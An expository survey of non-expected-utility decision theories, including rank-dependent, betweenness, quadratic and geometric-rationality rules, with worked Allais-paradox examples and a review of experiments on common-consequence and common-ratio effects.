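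### A value for every lottery

Half of the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof still works without independence. Let G(q) again be the gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. Assume two things that independence guaranteed: the agent prefers G(q) to G(r) whenever q is larger than r, and no lottery is better than the best outcome or worse than the worst. By continuity, every lottery L is then as good as exactly one G(q), and we can define V(L) = q. The agent prefers the lottery with the higher V. The other half, which substitutes gambles for outcomes inside a lottery, fails.

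Without those two assumptions, the agent's preferences must satisfy a stronger form of continuity. Starmer derives V from completeness, transitivity and the mixture form of continuity, but these are not quite enough. Suppose that every interval of probabilities, however short, contains lotteries of every rank. The mixture axiom then holds whatever the ranks are, even if they form a priority ranking that can't be represented by assigning a single number to each lottery. Debreu's theorem rules this out by requiring that, for any lottery L, lotteries at least as good as L never approach a limit that is worse than L, and lotteries at most as good as L never approach a limit that is better.

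V only ranks lotteries, so any strictly increasing transformation of V represents the same preferences. For example, the cube of expected utility is nonlinear in probabilities but ranks lotteries exactly as expected utility does. Independence fails only if no such transformation makes V linear in probabilities.

Most of the rules below also keep the requirement that an agent respect dominance, which means always preferring a dominating lottery to the one it dominates. One lottery dominates another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance.

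The test case throughout is the Allais pattern, which expected utility theory rules out. Someone with this pattern prefers a sure $1 million (A) to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million (B), but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million (D) to an 11% chance of $1 million (C).

### Smooth preferences and local utility

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, replaced independence with the much weaker assumption that V is a smooth function of the probabilities. A smooth curve looks straight under enough magnification, and in the same way a smooth V is nearly linear for small changes around any given lottery L. Let U(x; L) be the rate at which V rises as the probability of outcome x rises. If we move a small probability d from outcome x to outcome y, V changes by about

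d × [U(y; L) − U(x; L)].

An expected utility maximiser with the utility function U(·; L) would judge the move the same way. Machina calls this function the local utility function at L. An expected utility maximiser has the same local utility function at every lottery, while for other agents it varies from lottery to lottery.

Here is an example with made-up numbers. Let p₂ be the probability of $1 million and p₃ that of $5 million, and let

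V = p₂ + 1.15p₃ + ½(p₂ + p₃)².

The first two terms are an ordinary expected utility. The last term depends on the total chance of winning anything, s = p₂ + p₃. The local utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 + s for $1 million and 1.15 + s for $5 million. They are 0, 2 and 2.15 at A, where s is 1, and 0, 1.11 and 1.26 at C, where s is 0.11.

Going from A to B, or from C to D, moves 0.10 of probability from $1 million to $5 million and 0.01 from $1 million to nothing. The local utility functions predict the effect on V almost exactly:

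| Move | Estimate from local utility | Exact change in V |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.10 × 0.15 − 0.01 × 2 = −0.005 | −0.00495 |
| C to D | 0.10 × 0.15 − 0.01 × 1.11 = 0.0039 | 0.00395 |

So this agent chooses A and D. The extra chance of $5 million adds the same value in both cases, but losing one percentage point of the chance to win reduces the value almost twice as much at A as at C. In the probability triangle, the slope of the indifference curve is about 13 at A and 7 at C. The Allais choices require a slope above 10 at A and below 10 at C.

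Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, shows how local utility functions can also be used to compare lotteries that are far apart. He divides a straight path from one lottery to the other into tiny steps, values each step with the local utility function at that point, and adds up the results. If every step is an improvement, so is the whole move. It follows that an agent respects dominance if all their local utility functions increase with money. The agent also avoids every mean-preserving spread, a change that makes a lottery riskier without changing its average payoff, if and only if all their local utility functions are concave. Economists had already proved similar results for expected utility, and Machina shows that the results don't require independence.

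Smoothness alone predicts very little, as Machina acknowledges. He therefore adds Hypothesis II, under which the local utility function is more concave at the better lottery when one lottery dominates another. In other words, people become more averse to small additional risks as their prospects improve. In the triangle, the lotteries that dominate a given one lie above it, to its left, or both, so the indifference curves must get steeper in that direction, a pattern Machina calls "fanning out". A and B lie directly to the left of C and D, so an agent whose curves fan out may choose A and D but never B and C.

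### Weighting probabilities by rank

Another way to relax independence is to keep utilities fixed but weight probabilities nonlinearly. The obvious version multiplies each outcome's utility by a function w of its probability and adds the results, but this can violate dominance. For example, let w(p) = p² and let utility equal the number of dollars. A sure $100 then has a value of 100, while an even chance of $100 or $101 has a value of ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 101 = 50.25. The agent turns down a lottery that pays at least $100 and may pay more, because the lottery's weights add up to only a half. Machina considers this flaw serious enough to disqualify a theory even as a description of behaviour.

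Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, solved the problem by applying the weights to different probabilities. Wakker, in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, argues with diagrams that Quiggin's method is the sound way to carry out the original idea. The function g applies to the chance of getting an outcome at least as good as x, instead of the chance of getting exactly x. Order the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let qᵢ be the chance of getting at least xᵢ. Then

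V = u(x₁) + g(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + g(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where g rises from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1. The agent counts the worst outcome in full, because they are sure to get at least that. They then add each further gain in utility, weighted by g of the chance of getting it. This is rank-dependent utility. If g(q) = q, it reduces to expected utility.

Rearranging the formula gives each outcome a weight, g(qᵢ) − g(qᵢ₊₁), with g(qₙ₊₁) = 0. These weights add up to 1, and each depends on the outcome's probability and on how likely the agent is to do better. Dominance holds because a dominating lottery never has a lower qᵢ and has at least one that is higher.

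Part of the independence axiom still holds. If two lotteries give the same outcome with the same probability and the same chance of doing better, replacing that outcome with another in both lotteries does not change the agent's preference between them, as long as the new outcome keeps the same rank. Quiggin's axioms needed a repair, which *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) describes as a minor modification.

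#### The Allais choices with g(p) = p²

Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, and let g(p) = p². Each step up adds 1 to the utility, so the value of a lottery is the square of the chance of winning at least $1 million plus the square of the chance of winning $5 million.

| Option | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
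| B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |

The agent chooses A over B and D over C. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would also choose D over C, but would choose B, which has an expected utility of 1.09, over A.

In both pairs, the 10% chance of $5 million adds 0.01 to the value, but the extra 1% chance of winning nothing subtracts more in the first pair than in the second. Going from A to B lowers the chance of winning something from 1 to 0.99, which subtracts 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199. Going from C to D lowers it from 0.11 to 0.10, which subtracts only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021.

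Any utility for $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99, not just 2, gives the Allais choices. If that utility is k, B is worth 0.9801 + 0.01(k − 1), which is less than 1 when k is below 2.99. D is worth 0.01k, which exceeds 0.0121 when k is above 1.21.

More generally, moving a small probability d from one outcome to the next better one raises a single qᵢ by d, so it raises V by about

d × g′(qᵢ) × (the difference in utility),

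where g′ is the slope of g. For g(p) = p² the slope is 2qᵢ. So this agent pays most for an improvement that is already nearly certain, and very little for one that is unlikely.

In this example, V equals (1 − p₁)² + p₃², where p₁ is the chance of nothing and p₃ is the chance of $5 million. This is the squared distance from the corner of the triangle where the agent is sure to get nothing, so each indifference curve is an arc of a circle around that corner. The slope of the arc is (1 − p₁)/p₃, which is 19.9 halfway between A and B and 2.1 halfway between C and D. The arcs get steeper towards the left, as Machina's hypothesis requires, but flatter towards the top, where it requires them to get steeper too.

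This agent still satisfies part of independence. Mixing a lottery with "nothing" multiplies both chances in the table by the same factor, which multiplies V by the square of that factor. Two lotteries therefore keep their order when each is mixed with "nothing" in the same proportion. Ozbek calls this condition scale independence.

#### Buchak's risk-weighted version

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed the same formula as an account of rational choice, calling it risk-weighted expected utility. She applies it to agents who assign their own probabilities to states of the world, such as "it rains tomorrow", and choose between acts whose outcomes depend on the state.

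The main difference is in the interpretation. In expected utility theory, only the curvature of u can make someone cautious about money, so it has to capture both the falling value of extra money and any dislike of risk as such. Buchak separates the two. In her theory, u measures how good each outcome is for the agent, and g, her risk function, measures how the agent weighs the chance of doing better against the worse possibilities. Someone who values every dollar equally but has the risk function g(p) = p² finds an even chance of $100 or nothing exactly as good as a sure $25. Menahem Yaari had gone further in 1987 with a theory in which the utility of money is always linear, so g accounts for the whole attitude to risk.

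### Betweenness

Betweenness is weaker than independence. It keeps the requirement on how an agent ranks mixtures of two lotteries with each other, but drops the requirement on how the agent ranks mixtures of each with a third. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, takes the strict form of betweenness as an axiom. Under this axiom, a mixture of two lotteries ranks strictly between them, unless they are equally good, in which case the mixture is as good as either.

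The condition on equally good lotteries makes the indifference curves in the triangle straight, because every point on the segment between two equally good lotteries is equally good too. The lines need not be parallel. They cannot cross inside the triangle, because the lottery at the crossing would have two different values. But HET Website's *Alternative Expected Utility* points out that they can meet outside it, at a point that would require negative probabilities, and fan out from there.

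The economist Chew Soo Hong's weighted utility, published in 1983, does this with an explicit formula. Each outcome has a utility v and a positive weight w, and

V = (p₁w₁v₁ + … + pₙwₙvₙ) / (p₁w₁ + … + pₙwₙ).

An outcome with a weight of 2 counts as if it were twice as likely relative to the others. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and leave expected utility.

Suppose the utilities are again 0, 1 and 2, "nothing" has a weight of 12, and each prize has a weight of 1. A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.09/(0.99 + 0.12), or about 0.982, so the agent chooses A. C is worth about 0.010 and D about 0.018, so the agent also chooses D. The indifference line for value V has a slope of 1 + 11V, which rises from 1 at the worst corner to 12 at A and 23 at the best corner. All the lines meet at p₁ = −1/11 and p₃ = −12/11, below and to the left of the triangle.

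A weight of 12 looks extreme, but the example also assigns $5 million a high utility. If that utility were 1.3 instead of 2, any weight above 3 would produce the same choices.

In 1991 the economist Faruk Gul proposed a version in which the weights depend on disappointment. An outcome disappoints the agent if it is worse than the lottery as a whole, and the agent gives every such outcome an extra weight. Let β be the extra weight. V is then the number that solves

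V = [sum of pᵢuᵢ over outcomes with uᵢ ≥ V, plus (1 + β) × sum of pᵢuᵢ over the rest] / [sum of the same probabilities with the same weights].

V appears on both sides because the agent's valuation of the lottery determines which outcomes are disappointing. With β = 11, Gul's rule gives the four Allais options the same values as the weighted rule above, because "nothing" is the only disappointing outcome in any of them. The two rules differ for lotteries better than a sure $1 million, where $1 million is also disappointing. There the slope of Gul's indifference lines falls from 12 back to 1 as the lotteries improve, so the lines fan out in the lower part of the triangle and fan in above it.

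Dekel shows that all betweenness preferences with a best and a worst outcome, under mild conditions, have a common form. Take the indifference line through the gamble G(v), and imagine an expected utility maximiser whose lines all run parallel to it. This imaginary agent has a utility function u(x, v), which we can scale to be 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. G(v) then has an expected utility of v, and so does every other lottery on the line. The value of a lottery is therefore the v that solves

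p₁u(x₁, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v) = v.

The agent in effect uses a different utility function, u(x, v), for each lottery value v. A small shift of probability is an improvement if it raises expected utility under the function for the current lottery's value. If u(x, v) increases with x for every v, the agent respects dominance, and if it is concave in x for every v, the agent avoids mean-preserving spreads.

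These results resemble Machina's, but they do not require V to be smooth. Dekel constructs a set of straight indifference lines whose slopes change so irregularly that no differentiable V can represent them.

### Quadratic utility

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the next simplest rule in terms of algebra has a formula with squares and products of probabilities. Chew, Epstein and Segal (1991), in *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility*, study rules of the form

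V = sum of φ(xᵢ, xⱼ)pᵢpⱼ over all pairs of outcomes i and j.

V can be read as the average score of a pair of independent draws from the same lottery, where the function φ gives each pair its score.

Several rules above are special cases:

- If φ is the average of the two utilities, V is expected utility.
- If φ is the lower of the two utilities, V is rank-dependent utility with g(p) = p². The chance that both draws give at least x is the square of the chance that one does, which is where the squares in the worked example come from.
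- If φ is the higher of the two utilities, V is rank-dependent utility with g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)².
- If φ(x, y) is ½[v(x)w(y) + w(x)v(y)], V is the expected value of v multiplied by the expected value of w.

The example of smooth preferences was also quadratic, but not all quadratic rules are smooth in Machina's original sense. Chew and colleagues note that the rank-dependent ones are not smooth in this sense when outcomes can take any value in a range, although they still have local utility functions under a weaker kind of derivative.

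For a quadratic rule, the local utility of x at lottery L is twice the average of φ(x, y), where y is a random draw from L. So how much the agent values a small increase in the probability of x depends on how well x pairs with the outcomes already in L. In the triangle, the indifference curves are conic sections: circles for the rank-dependent example, parabolas for the smooth one, and hyperbolas for many products of two expected utilities.

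Chew and colleagues base the theory on an axiom called mixture symmetry. Suppose the agent is indifferent between lotteries F and G, and a ball drawn from an urn with red and blue balls decides which one they get. The agent may care whether there is a draw at all, but not whether red leads to F and blue to G or the other way round. In symbols, if F ∼ G, then

αF + (1−α)G ∼ (1−α)F + αG for every α between 0 and 1.

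Every quadratic rule satisfies this. If one expands the formula for V, the terms that combine F with G are the same on both sides, and the values of the two mixtures differ by

[α² − (1−α)²] × [V(F) − V(G)],

which is zero when F and G are equally good. Betweenness rules satisfy the axiom too, because they make both mixtures as good as F.

Mixture symmetry allows little beyond the quadratic and betweenness families. Suppose an agent has continuous preferences that respect dominance and never finds a mixture of two equally good lotteries worse than both. Chew and colleagues prove that the preferences then satisfy mixture symmetry if and only if they have a quadratic form above some level of value and satisfy betweenness below it, where either part may be empty. If the agent instead never finds such a mixture better than both, the preferences satisfy betweenness above the level and have a quadratic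 form below it.

### Geometric rationality

Quadratic rules can represent a concern for fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally deserving candidates for a single scholarship. John Harsanyi argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and with equal weights this sum is the same whether Ann gets the scholarship, Ben gets it or a coin toss decides. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, change Harsanyi's axioms to allow for fairness in people's chances, and obtain a quadratic rule that can rank the coin toss above giving the scholarship to either person outright. A simple rule of this kind multiplies Ann's expected utility by Ben's, counting the scholarship as 1 and its absence as 0. If Ann has a chance p, the product is p(1 − p), which is zero if either of them is certain to get the scholarship and reaches its maximum of ¼ when each has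 an even chance.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant's geometric rationality extends this idea to any number of utility functions, which may belong to different people or represent different concerns of one person. The agent has utility functions U₁, …, Uₖ with values between 0 and 1, and positive weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1. The value of a lottery is the weighted geometric mean of its expected utilities:

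V = (expected U₁)^w₁ × … × (expected Uₖ)^wₖ.

With one utility function, this is expected utility. With two functions of equal weight, it is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as the quadratic rule for Ann and Ben.

Garrabrant's main example is a couple, Alice and Bob, who want to decide together where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which they would accept. Here are some made-up utilities:

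| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

If California is not an option, the products are 0.08 for Atlanta and 0.12 for Boston, so the couple choose Boston. Suppose instead that they have to decide, before hearing about the job, where to go if Bob does not get it. With Atlanta as the alternative, Alice's expected utility is 0.48 and Bob's is 0.82, for a product of about 0.39. With Boston, the figures are 0.40 and 0.86, for a product of about 0.34, so they choose Atlanta. Mixing each option with the same chance of California has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

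The local utility function shows why. Up to a common factor, a small increase in the probability of outcome x is worth

w₁U₁(x)/(expected U₁) + … + wₖUₖ(x)/(expected Uₖ).

The better a lottery already scores on a utility function, the less weight that function gets. The chance of California already benefits Bob so much that a small gain for him now matters less than a moderate gain for Alice.

The rule depends heavily on where each utility scale has its zero. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every product by the same factor. But adding 0.5 to all of them changes the products for Atlanta and Boston to 0.48 and 0.32, so the rule now favors Atlanta over Boston, reversing the couple's original preference. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves the zero point arbitrary, so Bob's preferences between lotteries cannot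 determine it. Anyone who uses the geometric mean therefore has to choose a zero point for both Bob and Alice and justify the choice.

### When a mixture beats both of its parts

The couple may also strictly prefer a random choice to every fixed one, as in the scholarship example. An expected utility maximiser never does, because the value of the mixture pA + (1−p)C is p times the value of A plus 1 − p times the value of C, and this weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two values. Betweenness does not require the mixture's value to be this average, but it still requires the mixture to rank no higher than the better of A and C.

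A rank-dependent agent may consider a coin flip between two equally good lotteries worse or better than both, depending on g. Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are again 0, 1 and 2. With g(p) = p², a 71% chance of $5 million is about as good as $1 million for certain, since 2 × 0.71² is roughly 1. A coin flip between the two is worth only about 0.85, so the agent considers it worse than either. With g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², a 29% chance of $5 million is about as good as the sure million, and a coin flip between the two is worth about 1.15, so the agent considers it better than either.

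But a rank-dependent agent who avoids every mean-preserving spread cannot also like mixing. Avoiding every such spread requires a convex g, one that gets steeper as the probability rises, and with a convex g no mixture is better than both of its parts. Chew and colleagues count this as a weakness of the theory, because disliking risky outcomes and disliking a random choice between equally good lotteries are different attitudes. Quadratic rules allow any combination of these attitudes. For instance, if two utility functions are positive, increasing and concave, the product of their expected utilities gives an agent who avoids mean-preserving spreads but likes mixing.

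The attitude to mixing matters in game theory, where a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Many games have an equilibrium only if players may choose at random. A player who finds every mixture of equally good options worse than the options themselves will refuse to randomize. Dekel regards this as an argument for betweenness, which avoids the problem and still permits the Allais choices.

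### Descriptions of people and standards of rationality

Machina wanted a theory that fits how people actually choose. Chew and colleagues say their own theory has the same aim, and they describe rank-dependent utility as an attempt to explain choices like those in the Allais paradox. Gul's theory has a similar purpose. Such a theory succeeds if it predicts behaviour with few assumptions, even if the behaviour is foolish.

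Buchak holds that a rational agent may have any of a wide range of risk functions, including the one that yields expected utility. Garrabrant holds that a rational agent may violate independence for the sake of fairness. Epstein and Segal's rule is a standard for societies rather than individuals. Dekel recommends betweenness both as an attractive principle and because it allows for observed choices.

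Most of the research programmes that relaxed independence set out to explain why people violate it. That they all relaxed it is good evidence about how people choose, but little evidence about whether they choose well. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay that compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, nevertheless argues that the axiom must be too strong because several programmes with different motives all ended up relaxing it. The essay lists rank-dependent, quadratic and betweenness theories among the alternatives.

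| Family | Value of a lottery | Indifference curves in the triangle | Value of a small shift of probability | Can a mixture beat both parts? | Proposed mainly as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average of fixed utilities | Parallel straight lines | The same at every lottery | No | Both |
| Smooth preferences | Any smooth function of the probabilities | Smooth curves, which fan out under Hypothesis II | Set by the local utility function | Yes, for some agents | Description |
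| Rank-dependent utility | Gains in utility, each weighted by g of the chance of getting it | Usually curved; arcs of circles in the worked example | Depends on the chance of doing at least as well | Not if g is convex | Description |
| Risk-weighted utility | The same, with the agent's own probabilities | The same | The same | Not if g is convex | Standard |
| Betweenness | Average of utilities that depend on the lottery's own value | Straight lines, not always parallel | Set by one utility function for each indifference line | No | Both |
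| Quadratic utility | Average score of two independent draws | Conic sections | Depends on how the outcome pairs with the rest of the lottery | Yes, for some agents | Description; standard in the case of fairness |
| Geometric rationality | Geometric mean of several expected utilities | Straight, or bulging towards worse lotteries | Greater for utilities that the lottery serves badly | Yes, with two or more conflicting utilities | Standard |

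## How people respond when probabilities change

Most experiments on independence compare two choices that an expected utility maximiser must make the same way. In a common-consequence test, such as Allais's, the two options in the first choice share an outcome, which the second choice replaces with another. In a common-ratio test, the second choice multiplies every chance of winning by the same number, the common ratio, and assigns the remaining probability to winning nothing.

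In Ozbek's terms, a common-consequence test checks translation independence and a common-ratio test checks scale independence. A rule can therefore fail one test and pass the other. For example, the rank-dependent rule with g(p) = p² produces the Allais choices but no common-ratio effect.

Allais proposed both tests as thought experiments in 1953. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made them famous in 1979 with hypothetical questions about money. In one pair of questions, 80% of respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question multiplies both probabilities in the first by a common ratio of one quarter. Kahneman and Tversky took both effects to be general features of choice under risk, but later experiments suggest that the effects depend heavily on the stakes,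 the probabilities and the wording.

### Replacing a shared outcome

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed almost 9,000 observations from 81 versions of the Allais test. In 38 versions, significantly more people showed the Allais pattern (A and D) than its reverse (B and C). The reverse pattern was significantly more common in 16 versions, and the other 27 showed no clear difference.

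The table shows ten experiments from their data. They come from Kahneman and Tversky, John Conlisk (1989), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller (2012), Chris Starmer (1992), and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues (2016). The "shift" is how many percentage points of probability move from the middle prize to the top prize, and from the middle prize to nothing, between A and B. In Allais's own version these are 10 and 1.

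| Experiment | People | Top prize (2010 dollars) | Real payment? | Shift | Allais pattern | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | 75 | 751 | No | 33 and 1 | 59% | 0% |
| Conlisk, basic version | 236 | 8.8 million | No | 10 and 1 | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, gambles in stages | 212 | 8.8 million | No | 10 and 1 | 11% | 17% |
| Conlisk, pilot | 49 | 44 | Yes | 10 and 1 | 4% | 6% |
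| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 401 | 5.7 million | No | 10 and 1 | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 501 | 28 | No | 10 and 1 | 15% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 524 | 28 | Yes | 10 and 1 | 19% | 7% |
| Huck and Müller, students | 74 | 28 | Yes | 10 and 1 | 7% | 1% |
| Starmer | 124 | 17 | Yes | 10 and 10 | 9% | 27% |
| Baillon and colleagues, one of four versions | 155 | 23 | Yes | 20 and 25 | 3% | 56% |

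The first row is a reconstruction from published totals, because the original data are lost.

Huck and Müller's results suggest that the size of the prizes matters more than whether they are actually paid. Among the Dutch public, the Allais pattern was about twice as common with imaginary millions as with an imaginary $28, but paying the $28 for real made little difference. The two factors are easy to confuse because experimenters who pay real money can rarely afford large prizes. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate, in a manuscript version with 83 experiments, that real payment lowers the share of people with the Allais pattern by about ten percentage points. Once they allow for similarities between experiments from the same article, the effect of larger prizes is statistically significant, but the effect of real payment is not.

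The way gambles are presented also affects people's choices. Conlisk's basic version stated the overall probability of each prize, while another version split each gamble into stages. The final probabilities were the same, but the Allais pattern fell from 44% to 11%. Stages make it easier to notice the part that the options share, which is the basis of the usual defence of independence. But someone who chooses differently when the same gamble is split into stages does not fit any rule in the previous section, because those rules depend only on the final probabilities.

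The reverse pattern is most common when the shift is about even. In the last choice of Allais's version, the chances of winning are 11% and 10%, which look so similar that people may simply choose the larger prize. In Starmer's version, the chances are 20% and 10%, which are clearly different.

### Scaling down the chances of winning

The common-ratio effect is more consistent. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) collected 143 versions of the test, with 14,909 observations in total. They found the usual effect in 59% of the versions, the reverse in 10%, and no clear effect in 30%.

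The ratio has the strongest influence. One experiment in their data, by Jonathan Leland and colleagues (2019), shows this with real payments to 137 people. The first choice was between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40. The table gives the share of people who took the sure $30 but then preferred the smaller chance of $40. The last column is for a format that Blavatskyy and colleagues class as frequencies rather than plain probabilities.

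| Second choice | Common ratio | Plain probabilities | Frequency format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of $30 or 60% chance of $40 | 0.75 | 18% | 2% |
| 50% chance of $30 or 40% chance of $40 | 0.5 | 26% | 4% |
| 25% chance of $30 or 20% chance of $40 | 0.25 | 39% | 8% |
| 5% chance of $30 or 4% chance of $40 | 0.05 | 64% | 30% |

At most 5% of people showed the reverse pattern in any of these cases. Across all 143 versions, lowering the ratio by 0.1 raises the share of people with the common-ratio pattern by about five percentage points, and presenting plain probabilities rather than frequencies or stages raises it by about 21 points. Large hypothetical prizes strengthen the effect, as they do in the Allais test. Large real prizes seem to weaken it, but that estimate is not robust.

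### Can random error explain the reversals?

Random mistakes can produce a common-ratio effect even when a person's preferences satisfy independence. Suppose an expected utility maximiser prefers A to B, and picks A 80% of the time. Scaling down the probabilities to get C and D also scales down the difference in expected utility, so the person is more likely to make a mistake in the second choice and may pick C only 60% of the time. If the errors are independent, this person shows the common-ratio pattern (A and D) 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the time and the reverse (B and C) 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. An experimenter who compares these two shares will find a common-ratio effect. If the person prefers B to A, the bias goes the other way.

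In 2024 the economist Christina McGranaghan and four co-authors tried to avoid this problem in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. They asked 900 people for valuations, the amounts of money that would make two options equally good. Errors in valuations cancel out on average if they are as likely to be too high as too low. They found no systematic common-ratio preference in the valuations. The same people also made ordinary choices, which showed how noise can produce the common-ratio effect in people without the preference.

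Noise may not always explain the effect. In Leland's experiment with the smallest ratio and plain probabilities, 93% took the sure $30, but only 31% took the 5% chance of $30. Suppose everyone had preferences that satisfied expected utility theory and picked the option they liked less at most half of the time. Then at least 85% must have preferred the sure $30, since at most half of the others could have taken it by mistake. Those 85% must also have preferred the 5% chance of $30, and at least half of them, or 43% of the whole group, should have chosen it. Only 31% did, so random error of this kind can't account for the result.

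A systematic error could still explain the common-ratio effect, for instance if people treat 5% and 4% as equal. According to *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences*, much of the effect may also come from asking people to choose between two options at a time instead of ranking several. But people who ranked the options still violated expected utility theory in other ways.

### Jumps at certainty

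Kahneman and Tversky explained both effects by a special attraction to certainty. If this attraction were extreme, the value of a prize would jump when its probability reached 100%, which would violate continuity as well as independence. Suppose someone prefers a sure $95 to any chance of $100 short of certainty, even 99.9%. This person prefers $100 to $95 and $95 to nothing, but no mixture of $100 and nothing is exactly as good to them as $95.

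James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger looked for such behaviour in *Uncertainty Equivalents* (2011). They asked people what chance of a large prize, with nothing otherwise, was as good as a given gamble. This chance is close to the number q that defined the value of a lottery in the previous section. Under expected utility theory, it changes linearly with the gamble's probabilities. The theory fitted the answers well except near certainty, where it failed for about 40% of subjects. The simplest rule that fitted used one utility function for sure outcomes and another for everything else, so the value of a gamble jumps when its outcome becomes certain.

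Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested lotteries from all over the probability triangle and found that violations in the direction of a "reverse certainty effect" were much more common than violations that suggest an attraction to certainty. The reverse effect is unlikely to be a jump, because if the value of $100 dropped suddenly when it became certain, people would prefer a 99.9% chance of $100 to $100 itself.

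A sure prize also rules out getting nothing. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) argue that this is what people care about in the Allais choices. Their laboratory experiments supported an aversion to receiving nothing, but found "weak to nonexistent" evidence for an attraction to certainty. Someone who adds a bonus to the value of a sure prize may violate dominance by taking a sure $99 over a gamble that pays either $100 or $101. Someone who instead subtracts a fixed amount from a gamble's value whenever it might pay nothing violates continuity. They still respect dominance, because a dominating gamble never adds a chance of getting nothing.

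None of these experiments can show that people violate continuity, because a very steep curve between 99% and 100% would produce the same answers as a jump.

### Do people stand by their choices?

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked whether people regard their own violations of rules such as independence, transitivity and dominance as errors. Subjects first said, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed.

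Nielsen and Rehbeck offered 110 subjects six standard axioms and six control rules. Sixty percent of subjects endorsed all six axioms, and 65% endorsed none of the control rules, so they were not just accepting every rule. In the 2019 version of the paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that a majority wanted to follow the axioms and revised their lottery choices to fit, and conclude that most of the violations were mistakes.

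This conclusion depends on which people a study includes. Someone who rejects an axiom from the start and then violates it has no conflict to resolve. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) changed the design to include such people. It covered dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence, a condition on the parts that two gambles share. Between about 40% and over 80% of participants endorsed each axiom at first. Around 25% made choices that clearly violated an axiom, and almost 70% of these violations were intentional.

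Even a revised choice is only evidence of what a person accepts after seeing the rule and the conflict. They may have understood something they had missed, or they may have given in to a rule that sounded reasonable in the abstract. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three other ways to detect mistakes in risky choices: looking for specific misconceptions, asking how confident people are, and checking whether they behave the same way in a related task that has a correct answer. The three methods identified different choices as mistakes. Even if everybody endorsed independence, that would not show that rationality requires it.

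### Which rules fit the data

The best evidence for comparing the rules comes from an experiment that ran both tests together, at many different probabilities. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, recruited 2,102 people online and paid one in five of them a bonus based on one of their decisions. The experiment covered 20 combinations of p, the chance of winning in the original gamble, and r, the common ratio. For each combination, participants stated the top prize H that made two options equally good, in three tasks. With p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the tasks were:

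| Task | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | $9 for certain | 30% chance of H |
| Mixture | $9 for certain | 90% chance of $9, 3% chance of H |
| Long shots | 10% chance of $9 | 3% chance of H |

Under expected utility theory, H is the same in all three tasks. A common-ratio effect means people ask for a larger H in the plain gamble than in the long shots, and an Allais effect means they ask for a larger H in the mixture than in the long shots.

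When p was 0.8 or 0.9 and r was 0.3 or less, as in the classic experiments, McGranaghan and colleagues found both effects. When p and r were small, people still asked for the most in the plain gamble, but they asked for the least in the mixture. This is a common-ratio effect together with a reverse Allais effect. It also shows a preference for mixtures, since the riskier option in that task is a mixture of the sure $9 and the plain gamble. The participants' binary choices showed the same overall pattern, as do the older experiments. The Allais pattern is more common than its reverse by an average of 17 percentage points in experiments that used Allais's own probabilities, but less common by 3 points in the others.

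These results count against several of the rules in the previous section, at least as descriptions of the average person:

- Betweenness rules, including Chew's weighted utility and Gul's disappointment aversion, require the same H in the plain gamble and the mixture. People gave different answers across much of the range.
- Machina's fanning-out hypothesis never allows a reverse Allais effect. His more general assumption, that preferences are smooth, survives because it rules out so little.
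- Rank-dependent rules with a convex g, such as g(p) = p², never allow a taste for mixtures.

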